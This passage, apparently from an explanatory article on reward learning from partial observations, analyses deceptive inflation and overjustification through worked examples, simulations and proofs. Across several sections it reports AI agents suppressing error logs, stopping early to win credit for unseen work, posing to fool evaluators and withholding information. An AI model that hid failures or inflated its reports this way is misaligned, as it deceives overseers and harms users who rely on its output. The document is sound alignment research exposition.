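Hiding looks better when 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means the suspicion h is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83. At a suspicion of 0.9, the suppressed installation looks worth only 3.3, and training leads to the open one.

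This formula does not depend on the success rate. A more capable agent would hide fewer failures because it had fewer, but deterring it would take just as much suspicion. The threshold falls as r, the evaluator's penalty for a hidden failure, rises. If r is 5, suspicion must be above one half, and if r is 15, it need only be above a quarter. But an evaluator who never suspects a hidden failure will still reward it, however large the penalty.

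### When the best thing to do is stop

Now suppose that the installation succeeds only 10% of the time. An open attempt adds 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5 on average. An attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than a third of the time, so the agent should install the drivers and stop. Suppose also that the evaluator is very suspicious, with h = 0.9. The apparent return of a quiet log is then 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4.

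| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install openly | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install with errors suppressed | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Stop | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |

Training now selects the open installation, even though it fails nine times out of ten, because the evaluator rates a visible failure above a log that might be hiding one. This is overjustification, since the agent gives up 3.5 in true value compared with stopping and removes an underestimation error of 5.4.

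A more trusting evaluator would not solve the problem. At a suspicion of 0.5, stopping looks worth −2 and the suppressed installation −0.7, so the agent hides its failures instead, for a true value of −3.4. Even an evaluator with no suspicion would value the suppressed installation at 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2, more than the 1 it correctly assigns to an honest stop.

No level of trust or suspicion gets this agent to stop. A suppressed attempt that fails leaves the same log as stopping, and one that succeeds leaves a much better log. The suppressed attempt therefore looks better by p(10 + h(5 + r)), where p is the chance of success, and this is positive whenever success is possible. Raising the penalty for hidden failures doesn't help, because the evaluator applies the extra suspicion-weighted penalty every time the agent stops, but applies it to a suppressed attempt only when the attempt fails.

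### Example B: paying to show a success

The second task is to install Python and then, if it seems worthwhile, NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Python always installs and leaves a confirmation in the log. The default command for NumPy logs errors but logs nothing when it succeeds. Adding "--verbose" logs successes too, with a lot of detail that this user would rather not see.

The reward for Python is the same whatever the agent does next, so it can be left out. A quiet NumPy installation is worth 5, a verbose one 5 − r, and a failure −1. Again let r be 1 and the chance of success 0.5. The true values are then:

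- default command: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2
- verbose command: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5
- stopping after Python: 0

The agent should use the default command. But if the log shows that Python installed and then shows nothing more, the evaluator can't tell whether NumPy installed silently or the agent never tried to install it. The evaluator's optimism, u, is the probability they assign to a silent success, so they value this log at 5u.

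| After installing Python | True value J | J_obs when u = 0.9 | J_obs when u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default command | 2 | 0.5 × 4.5 − 0.5 = 1.75 | 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25 |
| Verbose command | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

An optimistic evaluator produces an agent that stops early. The agent gets most of the credit for installing NumPy without risking a visible error. Its overestimation error is 4.5, compared with 0 for the default command, and it looks better by 2.75, so this is deceptive inflation. The evaluator assumes that the agent installed NumPy when it didn't, but the agent doesn't suppress anything, unlike the one in Example A.

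With a doubtful evaluator, the agent always uses the verbose command. This lowers true value by 0.5 and reduces the underestimation error from 2.25 to 0, so it is overjustification. Emmons gave Filan a household version, in which a robot washes the dishes in a room with no camera and then carries out a porcelain plate to show that it is clean. This wastes time, leaves the plate in the wrong place and risks breaking it.

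Such a display could still be useful early in training. Emmons pointed out that an agent that works out of sight may have to put some effort into showing people what happened before they can give it the right feedback. The true value of an episode doesn't include that benefit, so the 0.5 is the loss from verbose logs to an evaluator who has nothing left to teach the agent.

The agent switches from verbose logging to stopping at the level of optimism where the two look equally good:

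5u = p(5 − r) − (1 − p)

u = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is (2.5 − 1)/5 = 0.3. The agent stops early above this threshold and logs verbosely below it.

The default command is missing from this calculation because it never scores higher than stopping. It leaves the same log as stopping when it succeeds and a worse one when it fails. Standard reward learning therefore can't find the best policy in Example B at any level of optimism, unless NumPy is certain to install, in which case the default command can at best tie with stopping.

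It also doesn't help if the user dislikes verbose output more. Raising r from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold to 0.2, and at r = 4 it reaches zero. Verbose logging is then worth no more than stopping, so the agent stops without installing NumPy, however doubtful the evaluator is.

### Does stopping early count as overjustification?

Lang and colleagues describe early stopping as deceptive inflation when they discuss Example B, but their table of simulated results also marks it as overjustification. This looks odd, because the agent shows nothing to anyone and has no work to justify.

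The table applies the definition correctly. When u is 0.9, a silent success has a true return of 5 and an apparent return of 4.5, so the evaluator underrates it by 0.5. The default command succeeds half the time, so its average underestimation error is 0.25. An agent that stops has no successes to underrate, so its underestimation error is 0. Its true value is also lower, 0 instead of 2, so it meets both of the definition's conditions.

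In a stranger case from Example A, which the table doesn't include, the installation succeeds 10% of the time and the suspicion is 0.5. The best policy is to stop, which is worth 1 and has an underestimation error of 3. Training instead produces an agent that suppresses its error messages, which is worth −3.4 and has an underestimation error of 0. Concealing an error message can therefore meet the literal definition of overjustification.

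The definition has the same gap here as it does for the robot hand that always misses. Underestimation falls because the agent does fewer good things that evaluators could underrate, not because evaluators see more of the good things it does.

Adding a third condition to the definition of overjustification, that overestimation must not rise, would sort the cases here as most people would. The doomed open installation and the verbose logs would still count as overjustification, while early stopping and the suppressed errors would count only as deceptive inflation. But an agent might hide some of its failures and over-document some of its successes in the same run, and the stricter definition would miss the over-documentation. That is a reason to keep the broad definition, as long as nobody reads a tick in the overjustification column as evidence that the agent kept people informed, which has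 to be checked by looking at what the agent did.

### Why suspicion cures one failure and causes the other

In Example A, with r = 1, suspicion has the following effects:

| | Suspicion below 5/6 | Suspicion above 5/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success likelier than 1/3, so an open attempt is best | Agent hides errors (deceptive inflation) | Agent installs openly (the best policy) |
| Success less likely than 1/3, so stopping is best | Agent hides errors (deceptive inflation) | Agent installs openly (overjustification) |

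The agent behaves the same way in both rows. Suspicion lowers the apparent return of a quiet log, and once it passes 5/6, the agent avoids quiet logs by installing openly. This solves the problem if the best policy never produces a quiet log. But if the best policy is to stop, it produces a quiet log every time. Suspicion of hidden failures then lowers the apparent return of stopping too, because the evaluator has only one number to adjust for two very different trajectories.

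Filan raised a difficulty with aiming for the right amount of suspicion, which is that the evaluator's belief affects what kind of robot training produces. If the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the robot is deceptive, training produces a robot that overjustifies, and if the evaluator thinks the chance is 1%, it produces one that deceives. To be right, the evaluator would have to find a belief that produces a robot matching that belief.

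In Example A, suppose the evaluator's suspicion is 0.5. Training then produces an agent that always suppresses its errors, so every quiet log after a driver installation conceals a failure, and the accurate figure would be 1. If the evaluator learns this and becomes more suspicious, further training produces an agent that installs openly. Quiet logs disappear, along with any evidence that could show the suspicion to be excessive. This is a good outcome if an open attempt is the best policy. But if stopping is best, the agent keeps installing and the evaluator stays too suspicious, because the evaluator never sees that a quiet log can be innocent.

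An evaluator might also choose how suspicious to be based on how that will affect the agent's behaviour. Emmons said that he and his co-authors had considered this and called it "strategically choosing B", after the symbol for the evaluator's belief. It treats training as a game in which the evaluator first commits to a way of interpreting what they see, and the agent then chooses whatever looks best under that interpretation. Emmons said that an evaluator who is too paranoid gets a robot that spends all its time proving that it isn't destroying the house, while one who isn't paranoid enough may teach the robot that destroying the house is fine.

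In these two examples, the evaluator would do well to lean towards suspicion:

| Case (r = 1) | Best possible J | J with a trusting evaluator | J with a suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, success 50% | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| A, success 10% | 1 | −3.4 | −2.5 |
| B, success 50% | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

Here "trusting" means a suspicion below 5/6 in Example A and an optimism above 0.3 in Example B. The suspicious evaluator gets a better result every time, but gets the best policy only once. This is partly because, in both examples, the agent can be open with fairly little loss of value and takes advantage of a trusting evaluator. The reverse could happen if the agent could only choose between doing good work quietly and doing the same work with a demonstration that reduced the overall value. A trusting evaluator would then get the quiet work, and suspicion would only add the loss from the demonstration.

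### Testing the calculations in a simulation

Lang and colleagues also ran the examples on a computer to check that a learning program would arrive at these policies. They replaced the human evaluator with a formula. For each pair of trajectories, it gave the probability that an evaluator who held the specified belief and followed the Boltzmann rule would pick one over the other. Example A has eight trajectories and therefore 28 pairs.

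The reward model was a list with one score per state. The program adjusted these scores by logistic regression until the choices they predicted came as close as possible to the evaluator's choice probabilities, which took 113,400 updates. A standard method called value iteration then found the best policy for the learned scores. It works out how much reward can still follow from each state and picks the action that leads to the most. With standard reward learning, in which the program assumes that the evaluator saw everything, the results were:

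| Example | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Learned action | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ | Failures marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Suspicion 0.5 | Install with errors suppressed | 1.5 | 0 | Deceptive inflation |
| A | 0.1 | Suspicion 0.9 | Install openly | 0 | 0 | Overjustification |
| B | 0.5 | Optimism 0.9 | Stop | 4.5 | 0 | Both |
| B | 0.5 | Optimism 0.1 | Install verbosely | 0 | 0 | Overjustification |

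All four learned policies match the hand calculations, and none is the best policy. Within each setting, all 10 training runs produced the same policy. This consistency is not very impressive, because the program learned from exact probabilities, without sampling noise. The simulation also provides no evidence about how people read logs, because the evaluator's beliefs and the way they turn into choices were written into it. It does confirm that the failures derived by formula also occur when a program has to learn its rewards, at least in a world with a handful of states.

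A second set of runs, again with standard reward learning, kept the chance of success at 0.5 and varied the penalty r and the evaluator's belief.

In runs like these, the agent may not change its behaviour exactly at the predicted thresholds, because a list of state scores can't always reproduce the apparent return of every trajectory. In Example B, trying to install NumPy before Python always fails, and the apparent return is 1 lower than for stopping, which is the penalty for the error. Once Python is installed, the apparent return of a failed attempt is 1 + 5u lower than for stopping, because an agent that stops may now get credit for a silent success. The failed state has only one score, which can't match both gaps, so the program can only approximate them, and this can shift the point at which the agent changes its behaviour.

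Example A avoids this conflict only because of the simplifying assumption that the evaluator is equally suspicious of a completely empty log and one that shows nothing after the driver installation. A visible failure therefore compares with silence in the same way before and after that step. If the evaluator found one kind of silence more suspicious, the conflict would return.

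## The theorem that one failure must occur, and the assumptions it needs

In the software examples, every trained policy that fell short of the best one showed deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Lang and colleagues prove that this holds more generally, assuming that a given state always looks the same to the evaluator. Their theorem compares two policies. The *best policy* has the highest true value but not the highest apparent value. The *trained policy* is optimal under ordinary reward learning, meaning that no policy has a higher apparent value, but it does not have the highest true value. Relative to the best policy, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

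Training on partial views can still produce the best policy, as it did in Example A when the evaluator was sufficiently suspicious and an open installation was worth attempting. The theorem applies only when training has settled on a worse policy.

### The proof

The proof starts from the link between a policy's average errors and the gap between its apparent and true value:

J_obs − J = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻.

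The rest takes three steps:

1. The trained policy looks better than the best policy and is worth less. Its gain in apparent value and its loss in true value are therefore both above zero.
2. Write the identity once for each policy and subtract. The result is: gain in apparent value + loss in true value = rise in overestimation + fall in underestimation.
3. The left side is above zero, so at least one term on the right must be too. If overestimation rose, the higher apparent value completes the definition of deceptive inflation. If underestimation fell, the lower true value completes the definition of overjustification.

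We can check this with the robot hand example. Always posing looks 0.48 better than reaching but is actually worth 1.4 less, which adds up to 1.88. Compared with reaching, it raises overestimation by 1.6 and lowers underestimation by 0.28, which also adds up to 1.88.

Steps 2 and 3 don't require either policy to be optimal. Lang and colleagues prove them as a separate lemma about any two policies where one looks better but is worth less than the other. An auditor therefore doesn't need to know the best possible policy, and can use as the reference any policy that is worth more and looks worse than the trained one. The result can fail if the reference is worth less than the trained policy. For example, the reaching robot shows neither failure when compared with a robot that always misses, because the reaching robot is better.

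### Why the theorem has to exclude ties

The paper's appendix restates the theorem without the condition that the best policy does not also have the highest apparent value, and that version is false. The proof starts from the assumption that the trained policy looks at least as good as the best one, but a later step holds only if it looks strictly better.

Suppose that the robot can grasp the object every time, and that the evaluator is certain that a hand over the object means a grasp. Always grasping then has a true value of 2 and an apparent value of 2. Always posing produces the same clips, so its apparent value is also 2, but its true value is 0. Ordinary reward learning counts both policies as optimal. Posing raises overestimation from 0 to 2, but by the paper's definitions it is neither deceptive inflation, because it looks no better than grasping, nor overjustification, because the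 evaluator never underrated the grasps.

In Example A, the suppressed and open installations look equally good when the evaluator's suspicion is exactly 5/6, and there too the suppressed one shows neither failure. That tie is a coincidence, but a tie like the one in the forgery case arises whenever bad work can leave the same record as the best work.

Changing the definition of deceptive inflation to require an apparent value *at least as high* as the reference's fixes this. The proof then covers ties, and the forgery correctly counts as deceptive inflation.

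### A limit on the value lost

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* gives a version with amounts in it. With evaluation error defined as J_obs − J, the bound is

evaluation error (trained) − evaluation error (best) ≥ J(best) − J(trained).

This bound follows from the equation in step 2. The trained policy's gain in apparent value is never negative, so leaving it out cannot make the left side larger. The bound holds with or without ties. For the perfect forgery, the two sides are equal because the evaluation error rises by 2 and the evaluator loses 2.

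So a bad policy can rank first only if evaluators' errors favour it over the best policy by at least as much as its true value falls short. This shortfall can't exceed the trained policy's average overestimation plus the best policy's average underestimation. If evaluators never misjudge any trajectory by more than 1 unit, the trained policy's true value is at most 2 units below the best policy's.

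Large errors don't imply a large loss, though. In one of the four-action examples, the evaluator overrated the chosen action but lost nothing, because that action was the best one available. Applying the cap also requires measuring the evaluators' errors, which takes a fuller view of at least some trajectories.

### Is this only bookkeeping?

A sceptic could object that all this is arithmetic. The proof works just as well with any other mistaken return function in place of G_obs, such as one containing a typing error. A policy that is best by the faulty scores but not by the true ones must either get more undeserved credit than the truly best policy or miss out on a smaller amount of deserved credit. This doesn't depend on what the evaluator believes or what the cameras show. The bound above doesn't use a belief model either, since it allows any imperfect reward based on what the evaluator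 observes.

Emmons more or less conceded this in his interview with Filan, who suspected the trade-off would affect any method of aligning AI when people can't follow everything it does. Emmons thought the proof needed only the gap between how good the world is and how good people believe it to be. RLHF is relevant because it maximises how good people believe the world to be. He wanted to check the mathematics first, but the three steps above support his view. Filan added that the same trade-off would arise even if the AI weren't trying to maximise anything, so long as people chose among finished systems by how good they looked.

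The objection is right about the proof, but the belief model explains why training would maximise this particular wrong function. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats ordinary RLHF as a case in which the program has a wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs, one where they always match the facts. With that model, the program infers the return function G_obs.

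A typing error could reward any behaviour, but G_obs is more constrained. It must give the same apparent return to trajectories that look the same. And if the evaluator considers only trajectories that fit the view, the errors within each view cancel out when weighted by the evaluator's belief. For example, the trusting evaluator of the robot hand gives a grasp a weight of 0.8 and underrates it by 0.4, and gives a pose a weight of 0.2 and overrates it by 1.6, so the weighted errors are −0.32 and +0.32.

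It follows that evaluators can overrate behaviour only if it looks the same to them as something better, and underrate it only if it looks the same as something worse. An auditor can therefore look for behaviours that evaluators can't tell apart, and a possible remedy is to make the differences visible. Thick white lines helped with the robot hand because they distinguished two trajectories that had looked the same, but they would not fix a typing error.

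### When the same behaviour can look different

The theorem's stated premise is that observations involve no chance. Without it, the program no longer learns G_obs. An invented example shows what can happen. An agent can do one of three jobs, and the evaluator chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1:

| Job | True return | What the clips appear to be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 | 3 every time |
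| Patchy | 5 | 10 half the time, 0 half the time |
| Dud | 0 | 0 every time |

(Work really worth 10 also exists, but it happens by luck, and too rarely to affect the comparisons.)

On average, the evaluator judges all three jobs correctly, and the patchy job is the best. But the evaluator picks the steady job over the dud 95% of the time, the patchy job over the dud only 75% of the time, and the patchy job over the steady one 52% of the time. No set of three scores reproduces these percentages, so the program can only fit them approximately. If every pair is compared equally often, the best fit ranks the jobs by their total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, the steady job wins about 143 times and the patchy job about 127, so training picks the steady job.

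The problem arises because the sigmoid curve is flat at its ends. A clip that looks better by 10 wins hardly more often than one that looks better by 3, so very good clips can't make up for very bad ones. The agent loses 2 in true value without deceptive inflation or overjustification, since both average errors are 0 for both jobs. When chance is involved, a failure is therefore no longer guaranteed to be one of the two named kinds.

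If the program records which clip the evaluator saw, the clip can count as part of the state. Each enlarged state then has only one appearance, so the theorem applies again, with errors counted clip by clip. The record is unnecessary when the evaluator reads a log file in full, because each state already has only one appearance, but it is needed when the evaluator reads twenty random lines of a long log.

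### Limited data and limited optimisation

Real training uses a finite number of comparisons, so the reward model adds its own errors to the evaluator's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that as a policy optimises harder against such a model, its learned reward may keep rising while people's actual preference for its outputs levels off or falls. Developers commonly add a *KL penalty*, which reduces the policy's reward as it drifts from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The book also recommends checking the final system against human judgements held out from training. This can reveal that the reward model predicts evaluators' judgements badly, but it can't reveal the evaluators' own mistakes about the AI if the new judges have the same partial view.

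*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a similar problem in which the learning program, rather than the evaluator, has the partial view. It makes a related split, bounding one error that shrinks as comparisons accumulate and another that depends on how well the program models its environment.

A policy trained in this way rarely has the highest possible apparent value. It might even look worse than the best policy, and then neither failure has to occur. For example, an agent in Example A that tries to install CUDA without the drivers performs badly, and evaluators can see this in the log.

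A useful result still holds if the starting model is the reference. Training with a penalty aims to maximise J_obs − λD, where D measures drift from the starting model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model has D = 0 and was one of the options, so any policy chosen over it must have an apparent value at least λD higher. If that policy's true value is lower than the starting model's, the lemma applies, and training has produced deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the starting model.

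Researchers can test this form of the result by measuring how good a model looks and how good it actually is, before and after training. If the model looks better after training but is worse, the conclusion follows without assuming anything about how much data the program had or whether it found the optimum. If the model both looks better and is better, the lemma is inconclusive, although evaluators may still overrate the model more than before.

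Imperfect learning could conceivably help. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* places it in the same setting as ordinary RLHF, except that researchers try to give the learner built-in leanings towards G instead of G_obs. Emmons described to Filan one way this might happen. A program that scores individual states, instead of whole trajectories, might learn that the parents liked the clean floor and not the broom going past the television, and then skip the detour. The theorem neither supports nor rules out this hope about how learners generalise.

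### Direct preference optimisation

For each pair of answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the one that the evaluator chose more likely and the other less likely. Its implicit reward for an answer x is

λ × ln(new probability of x / starting probability of x),

and DPO adjusts the probabilities until differences in this quantity, put through the sigmoid, match the evaluator's choices. With unlimited choices made from partial views and β = 1, those differences must equal differences in G_obs. Suppose one answer looks better than another by 1. Training then multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e^(1/λ), which is about 7.4 when λ is 0.5, whatever the two answers are really worth.

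Lang and colleagues reach the same conclusion through inverse preference learning, a more general method due to Hejna and Sadigh. This method converges on a policy that maximises an implicit reward fitted as closely as possible to people's choices. Lang and colleagues argue that the theorem therefore extends to DPO.

The extension holds strictly only as λ shrinks towards zero, because otherwise a model trained by DPO still gives some probability to answers that look worse and so doesn't fully maximise J_obs. The before-and-after version covers DPO without this limit, because shifting probability towards better-looking answers always raises the average apparent value, unless all the answers looked equally good to start with.

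### Evaluators who know the policy

If evaluators always knew exactly which policy they were judging and reasoned about it as ideal Bayesians, J_obs would equal J. Any policy that maximised J_obs would then also maximise J, so the theorem would never apply. The two are equal because J_obs would weight each trajectory by summing, over all possible views, how often the policy produces the view times the probability of the trajectory given the view. That sum is how often the policy produces the trajectory, which is the trajectory's weight in J. The evaluators wouldn't even need to watch, since anyone who knew that the robot always poses could correctly value it at 0 without seeing it.

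The evaluator has to revise this knowledge for every policy tried in training. Grasps and poses earn the same feedback, so a robot that grasps in 80% of episodes can drift towards always posing. If the evaluator's expectation stays the same, J_obs remains at 1.6 while J falls from 1.6 to 0.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, work out what a person would have to know to keep their beliefs accurate. If the AI's policy is fixed, they need that policy and a full description of the environment. If the policy changes from round to round, they also need the rule by which it changes. A well-calibrated set of probabilities over possible policies can replace exact knowledge. This is a weaker requirement, but being right on average over many policies gives little protection if training then selects the one that looks best.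 No human rater could do the calculation for a large neural network.

This also reconciles two things Emmons told Filan. He said that perfectly accurate beliefs would prevent both failures, but that a perfect reasoner could still face them if the robot worked in a room without a camera. In the second case, the evaluator starts with a sensible expectation about the hidden room but cannot revise it when the robot's behaviour there changes.

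### Other ways of choosing

People don't follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, so one might hope that a cleverer evaluator could choose in a way that leads training to the best policy. Lang and colleagues have an example in which no way of choosing achieves this. The story and numbers here are invented, but the structure is theirs. A repair agent finds a leaking pipe and has three options:

| Action | Result | True worth | What the evaluator sees |
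|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the pipe | New pipe (90%) | 10 | Dry wall |
| | Leak remains (10%) | 0 | Leak |
| Patch the pipe | Patched pipe | 1 | Dry wall |
| Do nothing | Leak remains | 0 | Leak |

Replacing the pipe is the best action, worth 9 on average. But a new pipe and a patched pipe look the same, so the evaluator's choices can't distinguish them, and the program gives both the same score. If a dry wall scores higher than a leak, patching scores highest on average because it produces a dry wall every time. If a leak scores higher, doing nothing scores highest. If they score the same, all three actions tie, and the agent would replace the pipe only by chance.

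The only condition on the evaluator's choices is that the probabilities of picking each side of a pair add up to 1. The evaluator could be shrewd, erratic or deliberately strategic, and the agent would still have no reason to prefer the replacement. Better judgement can't help because the evaluator lacks information.

The choice rule does affect which return function the program learns, and so which errors are possible. Suppose an evaluator values every clip as if the worst trajectory consistent with it had occurred, then compares those values by the sigmoid rule. This evaluator never overrates anything. If training still picks a policy that looks better than the best one but is worth less, the same algebra shows that it must have reduced underestimation, so overjustification is the only possible failure. A plain grasp now looks worthless because it could be a pose, so the robot tilts its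 wrist after every grasp to show that the grasp is real.

Filan doubted the Boltzmann rule's implication that real people's mistakes reveal the exact difference in apparent return between two trajectories. He suggested that asking people to choose between gambles, such as a given chance of one trajectory or the certainty of another, could reveal the same information on weaker assumptions. That would measure apparent returns more reliably, but it still wouldn't measure true returns.

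### More than one evaluator

Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator with fixed values, whose choices don't depend on mood or on earlier comparisons. Companies collect feedback from many people and usually pool it, which causes the same difficulty as noisy clips. If one person thinks answer A is better than answer B by 10, and two others think B is better by 3, they favour A by 1.33 on average. But with β = 1, the two who mildly prefer B outvote the one who strongly prefers A, so the pooled choices go to A only about 36% of the time and the program scores B higher.

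If the three people have different values, it isn't clear what "true value" means, and both definitions depend on it. Lang and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing to cases where a written document guides the evaluators' choices, such as a constitution or a model specification (a developer's statement of how its AI should behave). Such a document might align people's values, but it won't align their beliefs. Two raters can apply the same rule to the same log with no errors in it and disagree about whether it hides a failure. Each then has a different G_obs, and training on the pooled choices may maximise neither.

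### Agents that affect what people see

Of the premises, current AI agents most obviously break the last one, that agents don't directly control the evaluator's view, because many write the reports that people use to judge them. This is fairly easy to handle mathematically by counting the report as part of the state.

If a glowing report takes no effort to write and the evaluator believes it, the agent can attach the same report to any piece of work, good or bad. All of these combinations tie for the highest apparent value. Bad work with a glowing report then again looks exactly as good as the best work with the same report, and the original theorem doesn't cover this case. The guarantee therefore fails where the agent has the most control over its evaluator's view, but it holds under the amended definition, which counts ties.

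Emmons and colleagues show that whether an agent hides things when it can depends on its goal. They study *assistance games*, in which a person and an AI assistant share a goal but only the person knows what it is. Each sees part of the world, and the assistant's actions can change what the person sees. An action *interferes with observations* if some other action would have had the same effect on the world and given the person more information.

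In one of their examples, an assistant can turn on logging before it tries to install CUDA, which has a 50% chance of success. A person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on and reveals its failures. In Example A, training taught an agent to hide the same kind of failure. The two cases differ because the person in the game uses the log to make a decision that both players care about, while the evaluator in Example A uses it only to grade the agent.

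Even an assistant that fully shares the person's goal may have reasons to hide things, however. Emmons and colleagues find three:

- *It knows something it can't say.* A person wants to install one of several versions of CUDA, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software. By removing the incompatible versions from the list, it steers the person to one that works. If it could send messages freely, it would never need to do this, though the researchers point out that real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.
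- *It wants to learn the person's preferences.* The assistant can make two similar computers look like a choice between two very different kinds, see which the person picks, and use the answer in later decisions.
- *The person makes mistakes.* Under the Boltzmann rule, extra detail can make a decision worse.

The last case uses the same choice rule as the theorem. A person must pick between two command options, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. From a short summary, the person learns which option is better but not by how much, so they compare an expected 4 with 0. With β = 1, they pick correctly 98.2% of the time, for an average of 3.93. From the full manual, they also learn the amount. They almost never choose wrongly when the better option is worth 7, but they do 27% of the time when it is worth 1. The average falls to 3.86, so a helpful assistant shows the summary.

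An auditor who catches an AI withholding information therefore can't infer from that alone that its goals conflict with the user's. The definition of deceptive inflation partly avoids this mistake because it is based on errors in the evaluator's estimate of the return rather than on missing information. Emmons and colleagues avoid calling their cases "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can account for what it hides and still hold accurate beliefs.

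### How much harm, and when

The definitions behind the theorem don't distinguish degrees of failure, so making a decent job look slightly better than it was and concealing a disaster can both count as deceptive inflation. Filan suggested looking for a theorem that would quantify how much deception a given improvement in feedback removes. Emmons agreed that it should be possible to measure the trade-off between the cost of better tools for evaluators and the extra reward. He also said that the team had assumed that training reaches the policy that looks best and had not yet studied how it gets there. So the theorem doesn't show how likely training is to go wrong or which of the two failures to expect.

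*RLHS* (2025), a paper on training AI with feedback given in hindsight, objects that Lang and colleagues count only what happens during the interaction, not what happens to the user afterwards. This is a fair description of their examples, but their framework can also cover later events. A trajectory could continue after the evaluator gives feedback, and the evaluator would then have to guess the later states because they can't see them. In Example A, the extra penalty for a hidden failure is a crude substitute for those later states. The penalty is fixed, whereas the actual harm depends on what the user does next. Someone who checks the installation first loses a few minutes, while someone who trusts the quiet log may lose a day's experiment.

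## What feedback reveals when the evaluator's beliefs are known

Standard reward learning fails partly because it treats an evaluator's choices as judgements of whole trajectories. One possible repair is *belief-aware reward learning*, in which the program is given the evaluator's exact belief table B and searches for returns that would lead someone with those beliefs to make the observed choices. Lang and colleagues showed that this can prevent both deceptive inflation and overjustification, but that several return functions may fit the same choices and some of them lead to bad policies.

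The robot hand shows how this happens. The trusting evaluator thinks a hand over the object is a grasp with probability 0.8, and values that view at 1.6. A program that knows this, and counts a miss as 0, can write

0.8 × (return of a grasp) + 0.2 × (return of a pose) = 1.6.

The true returns, 2 and 0, solve the equation, but so do 1 and 4, which would train the robot to pose every time. More comparisons don't help, because grasps and poses look the same and every comparison involving either gives this same equation.

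### The ambiguity theorem

A return function is *feedback-compatible* if it would have produced exactly the same choice probabilities as the true one. Lang and colleagues describe all such functions using two sets.

The *kernel* of B, written ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero in each row of the belief table. Lowering the grasp's return by 1 and raising the pose's return by 4 is one such change, because 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0.

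The operation Γ adds up state rewards along a trajectory. Its *image*, im Γ, is the set of return functions that some choice of state rewards can produce. Many return functions are not in im Γ, including the apparent returns in Example B, where the single score for a failed installation can't match two different gaps.

The *ambiguity* is the overlap of the two sets, ker B ∩ im Γ. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who follows the Boltzmann rule with known beliefs. A return function G̃ is then feedback-compatible if and only if

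G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where G is the true return function, G′ is in the ambiguity and c is a constant. The proof is short:

1. Suppose G̃ and G lead to the same choices. Running the sigmoid backwards shows that the gap in apparent return between any two views is the same under both. The apparent returns under G̃ are therefore those under G plus some constant c.
2. Each row of B adds up to 1, so adding c to every return adds c to every apparent return. The remaining difference, G′ = G̃ − G − c, must average to zero in every row, which puts it in ker B.
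3. G̃ and G both come from state rewards, and state rewards can also produce a constant return. G′ is therefore in im Γ as well.
4. In the other direction, adding any such G′ and a constant moves all apparent returns by the same amount, which leaves every choice probability where it was.

If the evaluator sees everything, the kernel contains only zero, and the theorem reduces to the earlier result that comparisons determine the return up to a constant. When the evaluator sees only part of the behaviour, the remaining ambiguity is more serious than potential shaping because it can change which policy is best. The program also requires β, the sharpness of the evaluator's choices, but a wrong β would only multiply all the inferred returns by the same factor, leaving the best policy unchanged.

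### Example A: four returns that fit the same feedback

This example again uses the version of Example A with a success rate of 50%, a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure and a suspicion of 0.5. It also assumes that an evaluator who sees a success thinks the agent was equally likely to have used either command. After the drivers are installed, the evaluator's choices reveal apparent returns of 11 for a success, −4 for a visible failure and −2 for a quiet log. All four columns below reproduce these returns.

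| | True returns | Silent success favoured | Stopping favoured | Apparent returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open success | 11 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Silent success | 11 | 21 | 11 | 11 |
| Visible failure | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Hidden failure | −5 | −5 | −10 | −2 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| *Value of installing openly* | 3.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| *Value of suppressing errors* | 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| *Value of stopping* | 1 | 1 | 6 | −2 |

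(A "silent success" here means a success with the error-suppressing command. It still appears in the log.)

The second column follows a change that Lang and colleagues describe, which adds 10 to the reward for silent success and subtracts 10 from the reward for open success. The two still average 11, so no feedback changes, but hiding errors now looks like the best policy by a wide margin. A shift of 10 million would also leave the feedback unchanged. If the evaluator's belief is uneven, with probability q on silent success, adding 10 to its reward requires subtracting 10q/(1 − q) from the reward for open success.

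The third column relies on the assumption that the evaluator is equally suspicious of a completely empty log and a log that has no output after the driver installation. Under that assumption, adding 5 to every return for stopping and subtracting 5 from the return for every hidden failure also leaves the feedback unchanged. An agent trained on these returns would install the drivers and then stop.

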